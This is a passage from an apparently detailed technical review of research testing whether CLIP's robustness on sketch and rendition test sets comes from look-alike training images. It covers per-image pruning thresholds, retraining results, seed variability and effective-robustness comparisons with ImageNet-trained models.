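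The make-up of the two training sets offers a simpler explanation for this than the idea that CLIP depends more on look-alikes than ordinary classifiers do. Every image in ImageNet-Train is a labelled picture of one of the test classes, so even the least similar ones are relevant training examples, and those that remain after near-pruning still cover the task. LAION also contains many pictures unrelated to ImageNet's classes, so the order of removal matters much more. The two models also differ in architecture and in how they learn, and the experiment can't separate these differences from the effect of the data.

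### A core set of 100 million images

Since far-pruning did so little harm, Mayilvahanan and colleagues used it to build a smaller training set that would work for all six test sets. They ranked the images in LAION-200M by their similarity to the closest image in any of the six, and kept the top 100 million. They call this the core set. The table compares it with other sets of 100 million images and with the whole of LAION-200M (accuracies in per cent):

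| Training data | Val | V2 | Sketch | R | A | ObjectNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M, complete | 62.12 | 54.16 | 48.61 | 72.63 | 21.68 | 44.80 | 50.67 |
| Core set: closest to all six test sets | 62.80 | 54.72 | 49.23 | 72.30 | 21.60 | 43.64 | 50.71 |
| Closest to ImageNet-Sketch only | 62.27 | 53.77 | 50.21 | 72.67 | 20.77 | 42.95 | 50.44 |
| Closest to ImageNet-Val only | 62.79 | 54.35 | 47.53 | 70.40 | 21.65 | 43.70 | 50.07 |
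| Closest to all six, taken from LAION-400M | 61.90 | 53.11 | 48.11 | 70.14 | 19.43 | 39.30 | 48.67 |
| SemDeDup | 52.19 | 44.96 | 41.70 | 67.05 | 16.71 | 39.59 | 43.70 |

The core set averages 50.71%, close to the 51.09% of LAION-400M, which is four times as large. The set that SemDeDup, the deduplication method, reduced to the same size averages 43.7%, seven points below the core set. Taking the closest 100 million images directly from LAION-400M worked less well, probably because repeats of the same pictures took up much of the selection.

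Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the test images to choose the core set, so these scores are not a fair measure of how well the method selects data. They used no labels, but they favoured pictures that resemble the test images, which SemDeDup does not use. They acknowledge this and offer the core set for research into what makes CLIP generalise, not to compete with methods that ignore the test sets.

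The seven-point lead also doesn't show how much accuracy comes from similarity to the test images. In *Effective Pruning of Web-Scale Datasets Based on Complexity of Concept Clusters*, Abbas, Rusak and colleagues (2024) selected 112 million images without using a test set for the ranking. They started with another LAION collection of 440 million images, removed duplicates and sorted the rest into 500 clusters. They kept more images from clusters that were spread out and far from their neighbours. Within each cluster, they dropped the images nearest the centre, which they consider the most typical and easiest. CLIP trained on the selected images reached 64.1% on ImageNet with 27.7% of the usual training compute, compared with 63.0% for a model trained on LAION-400M. These figures are not directly comparable with those for the core set, because the starting collection had already passed extra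 filters for caption quality. Still, a good training set of about this size can evidently be selected without consulting the test images.

Near-pruning hurt accuracy badly because it can remove every image similar to a test image. Dropping typical images with the cluster method helped instead. That method only thins out crowded regions, so every kind of picture is still represented.

### What a bulk cut removes besides look-alikes

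The bulk cuts show that CLIP needs training images that broadly resemble the test sets. Mayilvahanan and colleagues call this result unsurprising and use it mainly to confirm that removing images by similarity is an effective way to change what CLIP learns. The cuts are too large to show whether CLIP's accuracy on sketches comes specifically from close look-alikes.

Even the smallest bulk removal deletes 50 million images, a quarter of LAION-200M. That is nearly a thousand for every picture in ImageNet-Sketch, or 50,000 for each of its classes, while ImageNet-Train has only about 1,300 images per class. Most of the deleted images can't be close look-alikes of the test sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues later used a narrower rule that removes only images closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet-Train image is, and it selected about 8.3 million.

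Many of the other images must be ordinary pictures of the tested classes, because CLIP's embeddings depend heavily on the object in a picture. Near-pruning first removes pencil drawings of guitars, then looser drawings and guitars on posters and album covers, and eventually plain photographs of guitars. Consistent with this, near-pruning with ImageNet-Sketch lowers accuracy on ImageNet-Val's photographs.

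A model trained on the remaining images may fail on a sketch of a guitar because it has seen no similar sketches, or because it has seen hardly any guitars. Only the first would support the similarity explanation. ImageNet models do badly on sketches even though they have trained on plenty of guitar photographs, so a fair comparison has to keep the photographs in CLIP's training set and remove only the images that are more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training images are.

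## The rule that matches LAION's similarity to ImageNet's

Some test images are closer to ImageNet-Train than others. For example, ImageNet-Train may contain something fairly close to a sketch of a violin but nothing much like a sketch of a guitar. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore set a separate similarity limit for each test image. They deleted LAION images until no test image had a closer neighbour in LAION than in ImageNet-Train.

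### The similarity gap

For a training set D and a test set T, they collect the nearest-neighbour similarities of all the test images in the set

S(D, T) = { s_test,i(D, T) : i = 1, …, |T| },

where |T| is the number of test images. They call this set the similarity gap. The name is slightly confusing, since high values mean that the training set is close to the test images.

Two training sets are compared on each test image separately, so S works like a list with one entry per test image. Matching only the overall distribution of similarities would be a weaker condition, because two training sets could have the same histogram even if one was much closer to the test sketches of guitars and the other to those of magpies.

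The aim is to find the largest subset of a large training set D_L, such as LAION, that has the same similarity gap as a small training set D_S, such as ImageNet-Train. If D_L contains all of D_S, every test image is at least as close to D_L as to D_S, because extra images cannot make its nearest neighbour more distant. Deleting images from D_L is then enough to make the two gaps equal.

The subset should be as large as possible because unnecessary deletions would repeat the problem with the bulk cuts, which removed ordinary photographs along with the look-alikes.

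ImageNet-Train is the natural reference because the question is why CLIP does better than models trained on it. But the method can use other references. For example, Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared similarity gaps for photographs of celebrities with glasses, using photographs of celebrities without glasses as the small training set.

### A threshold for each test image

The deletion has three steps:

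1. For each test image tᵢ, find the closest image in ImageNet-Train. Its similarity to tᵢ becomes the threshold τᵢ.
2. Compute the similarity s(tᵢ, x) between every test image tᵢ and every LAION image x.
3. Delete x if s(tᵢ, x) > τᵢ for at least one test image.

The rule deletes a LAION image if it exceeds even one threshold, even if it falls far below all the others. Mayilvahanan and colleagues call the deleted images "highly similar".

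Suppose the test set consists of three sketches, and LAION of two drawings (all figures invented):

| | Test sketch of a guitar | Test sketch of a violin | Test sketch of a teapot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold from ImageNet-Train | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.55 | |
| LAION drawing of a violin | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.50 | stays |
| LAION drawing of a kettle | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.56 | goes |

The rule keeps the drawing of a violin because ImageNet-Train has an image even closer to the test sketch of a violin. It removes the drawing of a kettle, which only moderately resembles the test sketch of a teapot, because nothing in ImageNet-Train comes as close to that sketch. "Highly similar" is therefore relative to ImageNet-Train, and a highly similar image may not look much like any test image.

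No single cut-off for all three sketches would give this result. A cut-off of 0.55 would remove both drawings, and 0.80 would remove neither. Near-pruning starts with the images that have the highest similarity to any test image, so it would delete the violin first and might never reach the kettle.

Researchers often use a single similarity cut-off to remove leaked test images from training data. *FineVision* (2025), which describes a large training collection for models that process images and text, flags any image whose cosine similarity to an image in any of 66 test sets is at least 0.95. *DataComp* (2023), which introduced a pool of image-text pairs from the web, uses a cut-off of 0.604. The cut-offs differ so much partly because they apply to embeddings from different copy-detection networks.

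A single cut-off makes sense for finding copies, since whether an image is a copy doesn't depend on what ImageNet-Train contains, but it works badly with CLIP embeddings. In a test with artificially altered copies, *DataComp*'s detector found 80% of them, and 90% of the images it flagged were true copies. CLIP needed a cut-off of 0.96 to match that 90%, and then found only 2% of the copies. The thresholds from ImageNet-Train are less vulnerable to this problem, at least for sketches, where they are most often around 0.65. If cropping or recolouring lowers a copy's similarity to a test sketch from 1 to 0.8, the copy still exceeds a threshold of 0.65.

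The three steps produce the largest subset of LAION within the thresholds, since putting back any deleted image would break at least one of them. The order of deletion doesn't matter, because the thresholds come from ImageNet-Train and stay the same as LAION shrinks.

The six test sets have about 167,000 images, so comparing them with LAION-200M means computing some 33 trillion similarities. According to the instructions for the researchers' code, available through Ecosyste.ms' *clip-ood*, the code splits the LAION embeddings into chunks, finds the k most similar images in each chunk for every test image, and merges the results into an overall top k. It then selects those that exceed the ImageNet-Train threshold. If a test image had more than k LAION images above its threshold, the extra images would stay in the training data unless they exceeded another test image's threshold.

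Mayilvahanan and colleagues also inspected the result by picking random test images that had a closer neighbour in LAION-200M than in ImageNet-Train and displaying their nearest neighbours before and after the deletion. For ImageNet-Sketch, the neighbours in the full LAION-200M were clearly more similar to the test images than those in ImageNet-Train or the pruned set.

### Why ImageNet-Train joins the training data

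The argument above assumes that the large training set contains the small one. LAION-200M was not built to include ImageNet-Train, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues added those images to it.

Without the ImageNet-Train images, the rule sets only an upper bound on similarity. In the example, only the drawing of a violin would remain, and its similarities to the three sketches are 0.60, 0.79 and 0.50, below the thresholds of 0.62, 0.80 and 0.55. Adding ImageNet-Train raises the highest similarity to each sketch to exactly its threshold, because ImageNet-Train contains the images that set the thresholds. The rule can't delete any ImageNet-Train images, since the closest one to each test image sets the threshold and none can exceed it.

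The difference matters most for ImageNet-Val. Most of its images are closer to ImageNet-Train than to LAION-200M, so even the unpruned LAION-200M would not match ImageNet-Train on its own. For ImageNet-Sketch, the addition probably changes little, because LAION has so many drawings that some are likely to remain just below most thresholds.

CLIP needs a caption for every image, but ImageNet-Train has only class labels, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues turned each label into a caption of the form "a photo of a {object class}". Users write the same kind of phrase for zero-shot classification. The added images are therefore labelled examples of the task being tested, and they should help on ImageNet-Val in particular. For this reason, the effect of the deletions has to be measured against LAION-200M plus ImageNet-Train, not LAION-200M alone. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also repeated the experiment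 without the added images, accepting that the similarity gaps would then match only roughly.

Their totals suggest the match may not be perfect even with ImageNet-Train added. The combined set has 200,966,589 images, about 1.14 million more than LAION-200M, but ImageNet-Train has 1.28 million images. If some of them are missing, a few test images may be slightly farther from the pruned data than intended, which would make the test a little harder for CLIP.

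### How many images the rule removes

Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied the rule to each test set separately and then to all six at once. They named each pruned training set after its test set, so "sketch-pruned" leaves out the images highly similar to ImageNet-Sketch. The "combined-pruned" set leaves out images highly similar to any of the six.

| Test set used for pruning | Test images closer to LAION-200M than to ImageNet-Train (%) | LAION images removed | Share of LAION-200M (%) | Removed per test image |
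|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 97.45 | 8,342,783 | 4.2 | 164 |
| ImageNet-R | 86.74 | 5,735,749 | 2.9 | 191 |
| ImageNet-Val | 14.88 | 377,340 | 0.19 | 8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 35.48 | 274,325 | 0.14 | 27 |
| ObjectNet | 61.62 | 266,025 | 0.13 | 14 |
| ImageNet-A | 45.53 | 138,852 | 0.07 | 19 |
| All six | | 12,352,759 | 6.2 | 74 |

Even the combined deletion is only a quarter the size of the smallest bulk cut, but the rule removes far more than copies. For ImageNet-Sketch alone, it removes over six times as many images as ImageNet-Train contains.

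The rule deletes few images for the four test sets of photographs. This includes ObjectNet, whose images often have their nearest neighbour in LAION, but one only slightly closer than ImageNet's. Retraining on training sets pruned against these test sets is therefore a weak test of whether look-alikes matter.

The six separate deletions add up to about 15.1 million images, 2.8 million more than the combined deletion, because some images are highly similar to more than one test set. At least 1.7 million images must be in both the ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R deletions, since those two alone would otherwise exceed the combined total. For example, a black-and-white drawing of a strawberry could easily be too similar to an image in each set.

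### What the rule leaves uncontrolled

The rule equalises only the similarity between each test image and its nearest training image. It sets no limit on how many other images lie just below the threshold.

To count the training images just below the thresholds, Mayilvahanan and colleagues divided each image's similarity to its closest test image by that test image's threshold, and counted the results above 0.9. With a threshold of 0.65, this means a similarity above 0.585. For ImageNet-Sketch, the pruned LAION data had about 8.9 million such images, 68 times as many as the 131,000 in ImageNet-Train, though they were a smaller share of the dataset (under 5% compared with 10%). Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect this large and varied group to strongly influence CLIP's accuracy.

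The rule makes the comparison with ImageNet-Train fair in how similar the closest training images are to each test image, but not in how many similar images there are. A stricter rule could also limit how many LAION images lie near each test image, but it would have to delete millions more. It would also test a different hypothesis, that CLIP benefits from many moderately similar images rather than a few very similar ones.

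The rule doesn't control style either. Cosine similarity combines a picture's object and style, so a photograph of a guitar and a drawing of a banjo could be equally close to a test sketch of a guitar. ImageNet-Train would typically supply the photograph, while LAION can supply both. The drawing satisfies the rule, but it may teach CLIP something the photograph can't about how pencil lines represent strings and wood. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to the earlier experiment, with which it shares several authors. It points out that the rule covers only the part of a style that the test sets include, and reports that many drawings and paintings had stayed in the training data.

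The rule also doesn't determine which objects appear in the remaining drawings. A drawing of a giraffe, which is not one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, can stay as long as it isn't too similar to a test sketch of some other animal. Drawings of the tested classes can also stay, especially where the thresholds are high. Eighteen test sketches have a near-duplicate in ImageNet-Train, so their thresholds are above 0.95. A LAION drawing with a similarity of 0.9 to one of these sketches may well show the same object in the same style, but the rule removes it only if its similarity to another test image exceeds that image's threshold.

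## Accuracy of CLIP after retraining on the pruned data

After the deletions, CLIP lost about a tenth of its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and a twentieth on ImageNet-R. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained one model on each of the seven pruned sets and one on the unpruned data. As with the bulk cuts, they trained a ViT-B/32 from scratch for 32 epochs (passes through the data) on eight A100 graphics processors, with 33,600 image-text pairs in each batch. All the models used the same code and settings from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP.

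Because its training set was smaller, the model trained on the sketch-pruned data again took slightly fewer steps, about 183,000 compared with 191,000 on the unpruned data. A model trained without 8.3 million random images would have controlled for this, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not report one. The difference is small, and if it matters at all, it makes look-alikes seem more important than they are.

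These are the accuracies when ImageNet-Train is part of the training data (in per cent):

| Training data | Val | V2 | Sketch | R | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 68.66 | 59.70 | 50.21 | 72.90 | 23.33 | 43.99 |
| Sketch-pruned | 68.34 | 59.52 | 44.78 | 69.35 | 22.70 | 44.12 |
| R-pruned | 68.71 | 59.60 | 46.92 | 69.48 | 23.44 | 45.08 |
| Combined-pruned | 68.05 | 58.61 | 44.12 | 67.88 | 22.15 | 44.39 |

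Sketch-pruning lowered CLIP's accuracy by 5.43 points on ImageNet-Sketch but only 0.32 points on ImageNet-Val. Unlike the bulk cuts, the narrow rule therefore removed images that help with sketches while leaving CLIP's ability to recognise the same objects in photographs almost intact.

### How large is the loss?

Mayilvahanan and colleagues report each drop as a percentage of the unpruned model's accuracy. Accuracy fell from 50.21% to 44.78% on ImageNet-Sketch, a relative drop of 10.8%, and from 72.90% to 69.48% on ImageNet-R, a relative drop of 4.7%, which they report as 4.8%. With the combined-pruned data, the relative drops are 12.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 6.9% on ImageNet-R.

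CLIP's accuracy fell by a smaller proportion on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-Sketch, partly because it was more accurate on ImageNet-R to begin with. However, its error rate rose proportionally more on ImageNet-R, from 27.10% to 30.52% (12.6% more mistakes), than on ImageNet-Sketch, where it rose from 49.79% to 55.22% (10.9% more).

About 49,600 of the 50,889 sketches in ImageNet-Sketch had a closer neighbour in LAION-200M than in ImageNet-Train, and pruning removed all of those closer neighbours. After retraining on the pruned data, CLIP classified only about 2,760 fewer sketches correctly than before.

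Accuracy also fell slightly less than the earlier correlation between similarity and accuracy would suggest. If accuracy rose linearly from 35% for the least similar sketches to 69% for the most similar, reducing a typical sketch's similarity from 0.8 (the most common value for LAION) to 0.65 (the most common for ImageNet-Train) would lower accuracy by about 8 points. The actual drop was 5.4 points. This estimate is rough because the relation may not be linear, but the smaller drop is consistent with the suspicion that some of the correlation arises because easy images have more neighbours.

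Mayilvahanan and colleagues call the decrease marginal, which understates it. Removing these 8.3 million images, about 4% of LAION-200M, lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 5.4 points, whereas removing almost half of LAION-400M as repeats lowered it by only 0.8. On average, each look-alike contributes far more to accuracy than a typical LAION image. Elsewhere they accept that look-alikes are clearly a factor, and conclude only that they are not the most important one.

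OpenAI's CLIP model of the same size scores 42.32% on ImageNet-Sketch, 2.5 points below the sketch-pruned model, even though nobody removed look-alikes from OpenAI's data. Training on OpenAI's data instead of LAION-400M therefore lowers sketch accuracy more (by 7.1 points) than removing the look-alikes from LAION-400M does.

### Spillover between ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R

Removing images that resemble either ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch also lowered accuracy on the other test set. R-pruning lowered ImageNet-Sketch accuracy by 3.29 points. Sketch-pruning lowered ImageNet-R accuracy by 3.55 points, slightly more than the 3.42-point drop from r-pruning. Mayilvahanan and colleagues attribute this to an overlap in style between the two test sets.

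The overlap between the ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R deletions can explain only part of the spillover. The six deletions together cover 12.35 million different images, and the four for photographs account for at most 1.06 million of them. The other two must therefore cover at least 11.3 million between them, so they share at most 2.8 million. So about half of the images highly similar to ImageNet-R, at least 2.9 million, were still in the sketch-pruned data. CLIP still did about as badly on ImageNet-R as when all of those images had been removed.

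ImageNet-R has only 200 of ImageNet-Sketch's 1,000 classes. If r-pruning had hurt the recognition of sketches in those 200 classes alone, accuracy on them would have had to fall by about 16 points to produce the overall drop of 3.29 points. That seems too much, given that sketch-pruning, which targets all 1,000 classes, lowered overall accuracy by 5.4 points. More likely, r-pruning also made CLIP worse at recognizing sketches of objects that ImageNet-R does not contain. Accuracies for each class would settle this, but the paper gives only overall accuracy.

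When Mayilvahanan and colleagues pruned for all six test sets at once, accuracy fell by 6.1 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 5.0 on ImageNet-R, less than the 8.7 and 7.0 points obtained by adding the separate losses from sketch-pruning and r-pruning. The combined pruning removed four million more images than sketch-pruning alone, but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by only 0.7 points more.

### The same experiment without ImageNet-Train

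Adding ImageNet-Train to LAION-200M raised accuracy by 6.5 points on ImageNet-Val and 1.6 on ImageNet-Sketch. One might therefore suspect that these labelled photographs propped up the pruned models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated all seven deletions without them (accuracies in per cent):

| Training data | Val | V2 | Sketch | R | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M, unpruned | 62.12 | 54.16 | 48.61 | 72.63 | 21.68 | 44.80 |
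| Sketch-pruned | 61.55 | 53.53 | 43.22 | 69.60 | 22.28 | 42.77 |
| R-pruned | 61.73 | 54.10 | 45.66 | 68.28 | 21.67 | 42.90 |
| Combined-pruned | 61.50 | 53.65 | 41.97 | 67.25 | 21.72 | 42.23 |

Sketch-pruning lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 5.39 points (a relative drop of 11.1%), almost exactly as much as before. R-pruning lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 4.35 points (a relative drop of 6.0%), about one point more than before. The ImageNet photographs may have reduced the loss slightly, but CLIP keeps most of its accuracy on renditions without them.

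The spillover appears again. This time r-pruning lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 4.35 points and sketch-pruning lowered it by 3.03, which is the order one would expect. The reversed order in the first series was probably due to chance.

### The four sets of photographs

The rule removed under 0.2% of LAION-200M for each of the photographic test sets, and accuracy hardly moved. The table shows each test set's accuracy before and after the deletion of its own look-alikes (in per cent):

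| Test set | With ImageNet-Train: unpruned | Pruned | Without ImageNet-Train: unpruned | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Val | 68.66 | 68.62 | 62.12 | 62.12 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 59.70 | 59.84 | 54.16 | 53.83 |
| ImageNet-A | 23.33 | 22.99 | 21.68 | 21.63 |
| ObjectNet | 43.99 | 43.73 | 44.80 | 42.80 |

These results are only weak evidence against the similarity explanation, because LAION was never much closer to these photographs than ImageNet-Train was. The explanation has to be tested on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R.

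The two-point drop on ObjectNet without ImageNet-Train is the one apparent exception. Removing ObjectNet's look-alikes can't explain the drop, because deletions aimed at other test sets lowered ObjectNet accuracy by similar amounts. Pruning for ImageNet-Val, for instance, also lowered it by 2.0 points.

### How much do the results vary by chance?

Two CLIP models trained on the same data will differ a little, because training starts from random weights and usually shuffles the data. Researchers normally measure this variation by repeating a run with several random seeds. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report no repeats, so each figure above comes from a single model.

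Their own results allow an estimate. The four deletions for photographic test sets change so little of the data that the resulting models are close to repeats of the unpruned one. This gives five near-identical training sets in each series. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy among the five (in per cent):

| Test set | With ImageNet-Train | Without ImageNet-Train |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Val | 68.62–68.85 | 62.12–62.49 |
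| ImageNet-V2 | 59.37–60.05 | 53.83–54.76 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 49.58–50.45 | 48.38–49.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 72.44–72.90 | 72.15–72.90 |
| ImageNet-A | 22.70–23.47 | 21.45–22.64 |
| ObjectNet | 43.73–45.33 | 42.79–44.80 |

On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the five models stay within a point of each other. The drops from sketch-pruning and r-pruning are larger, at 3 to 5.5 points, and occur in both series, so they are real. Differences of a few tenths of a point, such as the one between sketch-pruning and r-pruning on ImageNet-R in the first series, are not meaningful.

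Accuracy on ObjectNet is much less stable. Without ImageNet-Train, all seven pruned models scored 1.4 to 2.6 points below the unpruned one. With ImageNet-Train, six of the seven scored above it, by up to 1.3 points. The same LAION images were missing in both series, so removing them probably didn't cause both patterns. Perhaps the unpruned model in the first series happened to score unusually high on ObjectNet and the one in the second unusually low.

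This instability also leads to two errors in the paper's text. The paper says that the four small deletions changed accuracy by less than 1% in relative terms on every test set, but pruning for ImageNet-V2 raised ObjectNet accuracy by 3%. It also says that the combined-pruned model was worse than the unpruned one on all six sets, but the combined-pruned model was 0.4 points better on ObjectNet. Neither error affects the results for renditions.

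Studies with repeated seeds find variation of a similar size. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) trained two CLIP configurations with three seeds each and found standard deviations of 0.27 and 0.40 points in average zero-shot performance. Scores on single test sets may well vary more, because averaging over many tests hides some of the variation on each one.

*Active Data Curation Effectively Distills Large-Scale Multimodal Models* (2024) ranked 34 candidate tests by how much their scores varied when only a model's initial weights changed, using five models in each of three setups. The researchers kept the more stable tests, including all six ImageNet test sets used here. Most of these runs used a smaller image encoder than ViT-B/32, but the researchers found consistent variation when they moved up to that size. They dropped SVHN, the house-number dataset, as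 too unstable. SVHN was one of the two datasets in the earlier check on whether near-pruning had just removed LAION's best images, which is a further reason for caution about that check.

### Larger models and newer data

All the retrained models used ViT-B/32, the smallest vision transformer that OpenAI released with CLIP, so the results don't show how much a larger model would depend on look-alikes. It might depend on them more, because it can memorise more of its training data, or less, because it learns better general features.

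Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a larger model or a newer dataset as of December 2026. The project page of Mayilvahanan and colleagues lists no news after the paper's acceptance at ICLR in early 2024. For the closest follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained about 28 more CLIP models on other selections from LAION-200M. These were also ViT-B/32 models, and training them all took about 8,000 A100 hours.

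The computation required is one likely reason for the lack of repeats. The original experiment involved 16 training runs across both series, including their unpruned models. According to the compute figures in *DataComp*, ViT-L/14, a common larger model, takes about 12 times as much computation per training example as ViT-B/32.

Several newer projects remove test images from their training data, but for a different purpose. *DataComp* discarded about 2.8% of its downloaded samples as near-copies of test images before training models up to ViT-L/14. This step targeted copies and did not try to match ImageNet's similarity to the test sets. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) likewise cleaned every training set before training any model on it. This makes its comparisons between datasets fair, but leaves no uncleaned model to show how the removal affected accuracy. Its filter also keeps test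 images paired with a different question and answer, which the researchers consider legitimate training material.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the result would carry over. In the follow-up, Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite earlier experiments by other groups to argue that robustness depends mainly on the training data and much less on the architecture. In a small related test in *DataComp*, researchers trained a ViT-B/32 on seven versions of a web dataset, six of them filtered in different ways. They repeated this with ConvNeXt, a different type of network that needs about as much computation, and the seven versions ranked in the same order on ImageNet. But when they trained small models for ten times as many steps, the order of some filtering methods changed drastically, so conclusions about data can still depend on how long a model trains. How much a ViT-L/14 trained on sketch-pruned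 data would lose on ImageNet-Sketch remains unknown.

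## Comparing the retrained models with ImageNet-trained models

After sketch-pruning, CLIP still classified 44.78% of ImageNet-Sketch correctly. This score should be judged against those of ImageNet models, since the deletion rule left CLIP's closest training images no more similar to the sketches than theirs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues list a score of 27.58% for a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet alone. But this network is better than the sketch-pruned CLIP on ordinary photographs, scoring 77.21% on ImageNet-Val compared with CLIP's 68.34%. A fairer comparison needs an ImageNet model with the same accuracy as CLIP on photographs, and researchers usually calculate how such a model would score instead of training one.

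### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) introduced the calculation, which is called effective robustness. It is a model's accuracy on a shifted test set beyond what ImageNet-trained models with the same ImageNet accuracy achieve. Suppose one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second does slightly better on the shifted test, but only because it is more accurate on the standard one, and it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. Taori and colleagues wanted a measure that would favour the first model.

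To find out what ImageNet models achieve, they used 78 standard models, trained on ImageNet-Train without any special measures for robustness. Among these models, accuracy on a shifted test set rises with ImageNet accuracy along a nearly straight line, provided that both are on the logit scale:

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

This scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so that an improvement from 98% to 99% counts for about as much as one from 50% to 67%. The line gives the expected shifted accuracy for any ImageNet accuracy x,

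β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b),

where expit reverses the logit and a linear regression supplies w and b. The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above the line:

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ImageNet(f)).

A model can score well on this measure simply by having low ImageNet accuracy, so Taori and colleagues also checked whether a technique raised accuracy on the shifted test sets.

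Most techniques for making models robust left them close to the line, as did training on a random part of ImageNet-Train, which lowered both accuracies together. The main exceptions were some models trained on much more data, with an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R. More data was not enough by itself, since several networks trained on 100 million Flickr images had an effective robustness near zero or below. Before CLIP was released, Taori and colleagues warned that the extra data might contain renditions, a suspicion later raised about CLIP too. They asked the makers of one collection, a billion Instagram images, for more information about it.

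### Images or captions?

CLIP had far higher effective robustness than earlier models, but it differed from them in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*: the amount of training data, its source, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the training objective of matching images with their captions. The earlier experiments with parts of ImageNet-Train had already ruled out the amount of training data.

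ImageNet-Captions pairs 463,622 photographs from ImageNet-Train with their original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags, so that the effect of the captions can be separated from that of the images. A CLIP model trained on these photographs and their text showed roughly the same relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under distribution shift as ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs with ImageNet labels. The CLIP model scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, while a classifier trained on 30% of the photographs scored 29.3% and 3.6%. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder made the CLIP model more accurate, but no more robust than expected for its ImageNet accuracy.

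This shows that captions don't make a model robust when the images are ImageNet's. Fang and colleagues then tested whether images from elsewhere make a model robust without captions. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million Flickr images with English text. CLIP models trained on it lie above the ImageNet line. They took an image encoder that had learned from these images without any text and trained it further as an ordinary classifier on 1.7 million of them, which they labeled by searching the captions for ImageNet class names. The classifier reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. Its effective robustness was also similar, although it had no language model and its training used text only to find class names.

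More than a hundred variations of the test prompts made no real difference to robustness, and neither did other contrastive training methods on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training distribution. Captions help only indirectly, because they let researchers train on varied web images that nobody has labelled. Later evidence in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) supports this conclusion. CLIP models trained on LAION and on another dataset, WIT, follow different robustness trends, while models trained on LAION subsets of 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion images follow the same trend.

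Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied whether web images help because they are varied or because many of them are sketches, which Fang and colleagues had not tested.

### Thirty points above the line

Mayilvahanan and colleagues base their central argument on the ImageNet line from Fang and colleagues. By their estimate, an ImageNet-trained model that matches the sketch-pruned model's 68.34% on ImageNet-Val should score roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The sketch-pruned model scores 44.78%, about 30 points higher. They conclude that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn features that generalise better.

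The same line can be used to estimate how much look-alikes contribute. The unpruned model scores 50.21%, about 36 points above the expected 14%. Pruning removes 5.4 of those points, or 15%. This share is calculated from the figures of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who do not report it themselves.

The published 14% is probably too low, judging by a rough check against two ImageNet-trained models. AlexNet scores 56.5% on ImageNet-Val and about 12% on ImageNet-Sketch, while the ResNet-101 scores 77.21% and 27.58%. If 14% were right, sketch accuracy would rise only 2 points as ImageNet accuracy rose from 56.5% to 68.3%, then more than 13 points over the next 9. A straight line through the two models on the logit scale (w ≈ 1.07, b ≈ −2.27) predicts about 19% at 68.34%. The sketch-pruned model trained without ImageNet-Train has an ImageNet accuracy of 61.55%, for which the line predicts 14.6%,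 so the published 14% may belong to that model.

The correction changes little, although a line through two points is a crude substitute for a regression on dozens of models. With an expected accuracy of 19%, the sketch-pruned model is still almost 26 points above the line, and the share of the gap that pruning removes rises from 15% to 17%.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues add that the effect is even larger on other test sets. This is plausible for ImageNet-R, where the r-pruned model scores 69.48% and the ResNet-101 only 39.81%, even though the ResNet-101 is much more accurate on ImageNet. It cannot be true of ImageNet-A, where the pruned models score less than 24%, or of ImageNet-V2, where ordinary classifiers lose only 11 to 14 points, too few for CLIP to beat them by 30.

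### A second reference test set

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) raises a more serious objection to using ImageNet accuracy as the reference. ImageNet-Val resembles the training data of ImageNet models, but not that of a model trained on web images. The web-trained model does relatively badly on ImageNet-Val, so the line predicts a low score for it on sketches, and its actual score looks impressive by comparison.

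The choice of reference test set can change which models appear more robust. One comparison used 36 models trained on ImageNet and 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, with ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models generally appeared more robust when ImageNet accuracy was the reference, but the ImageNet models mostly did when the reference was accuracy on held-out YFCC images, even though the models and their ImageNet-V2 scores were the same.

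Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from two references at once, one for each kind of training data. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on held-out images from the other source, the expected accuracy is

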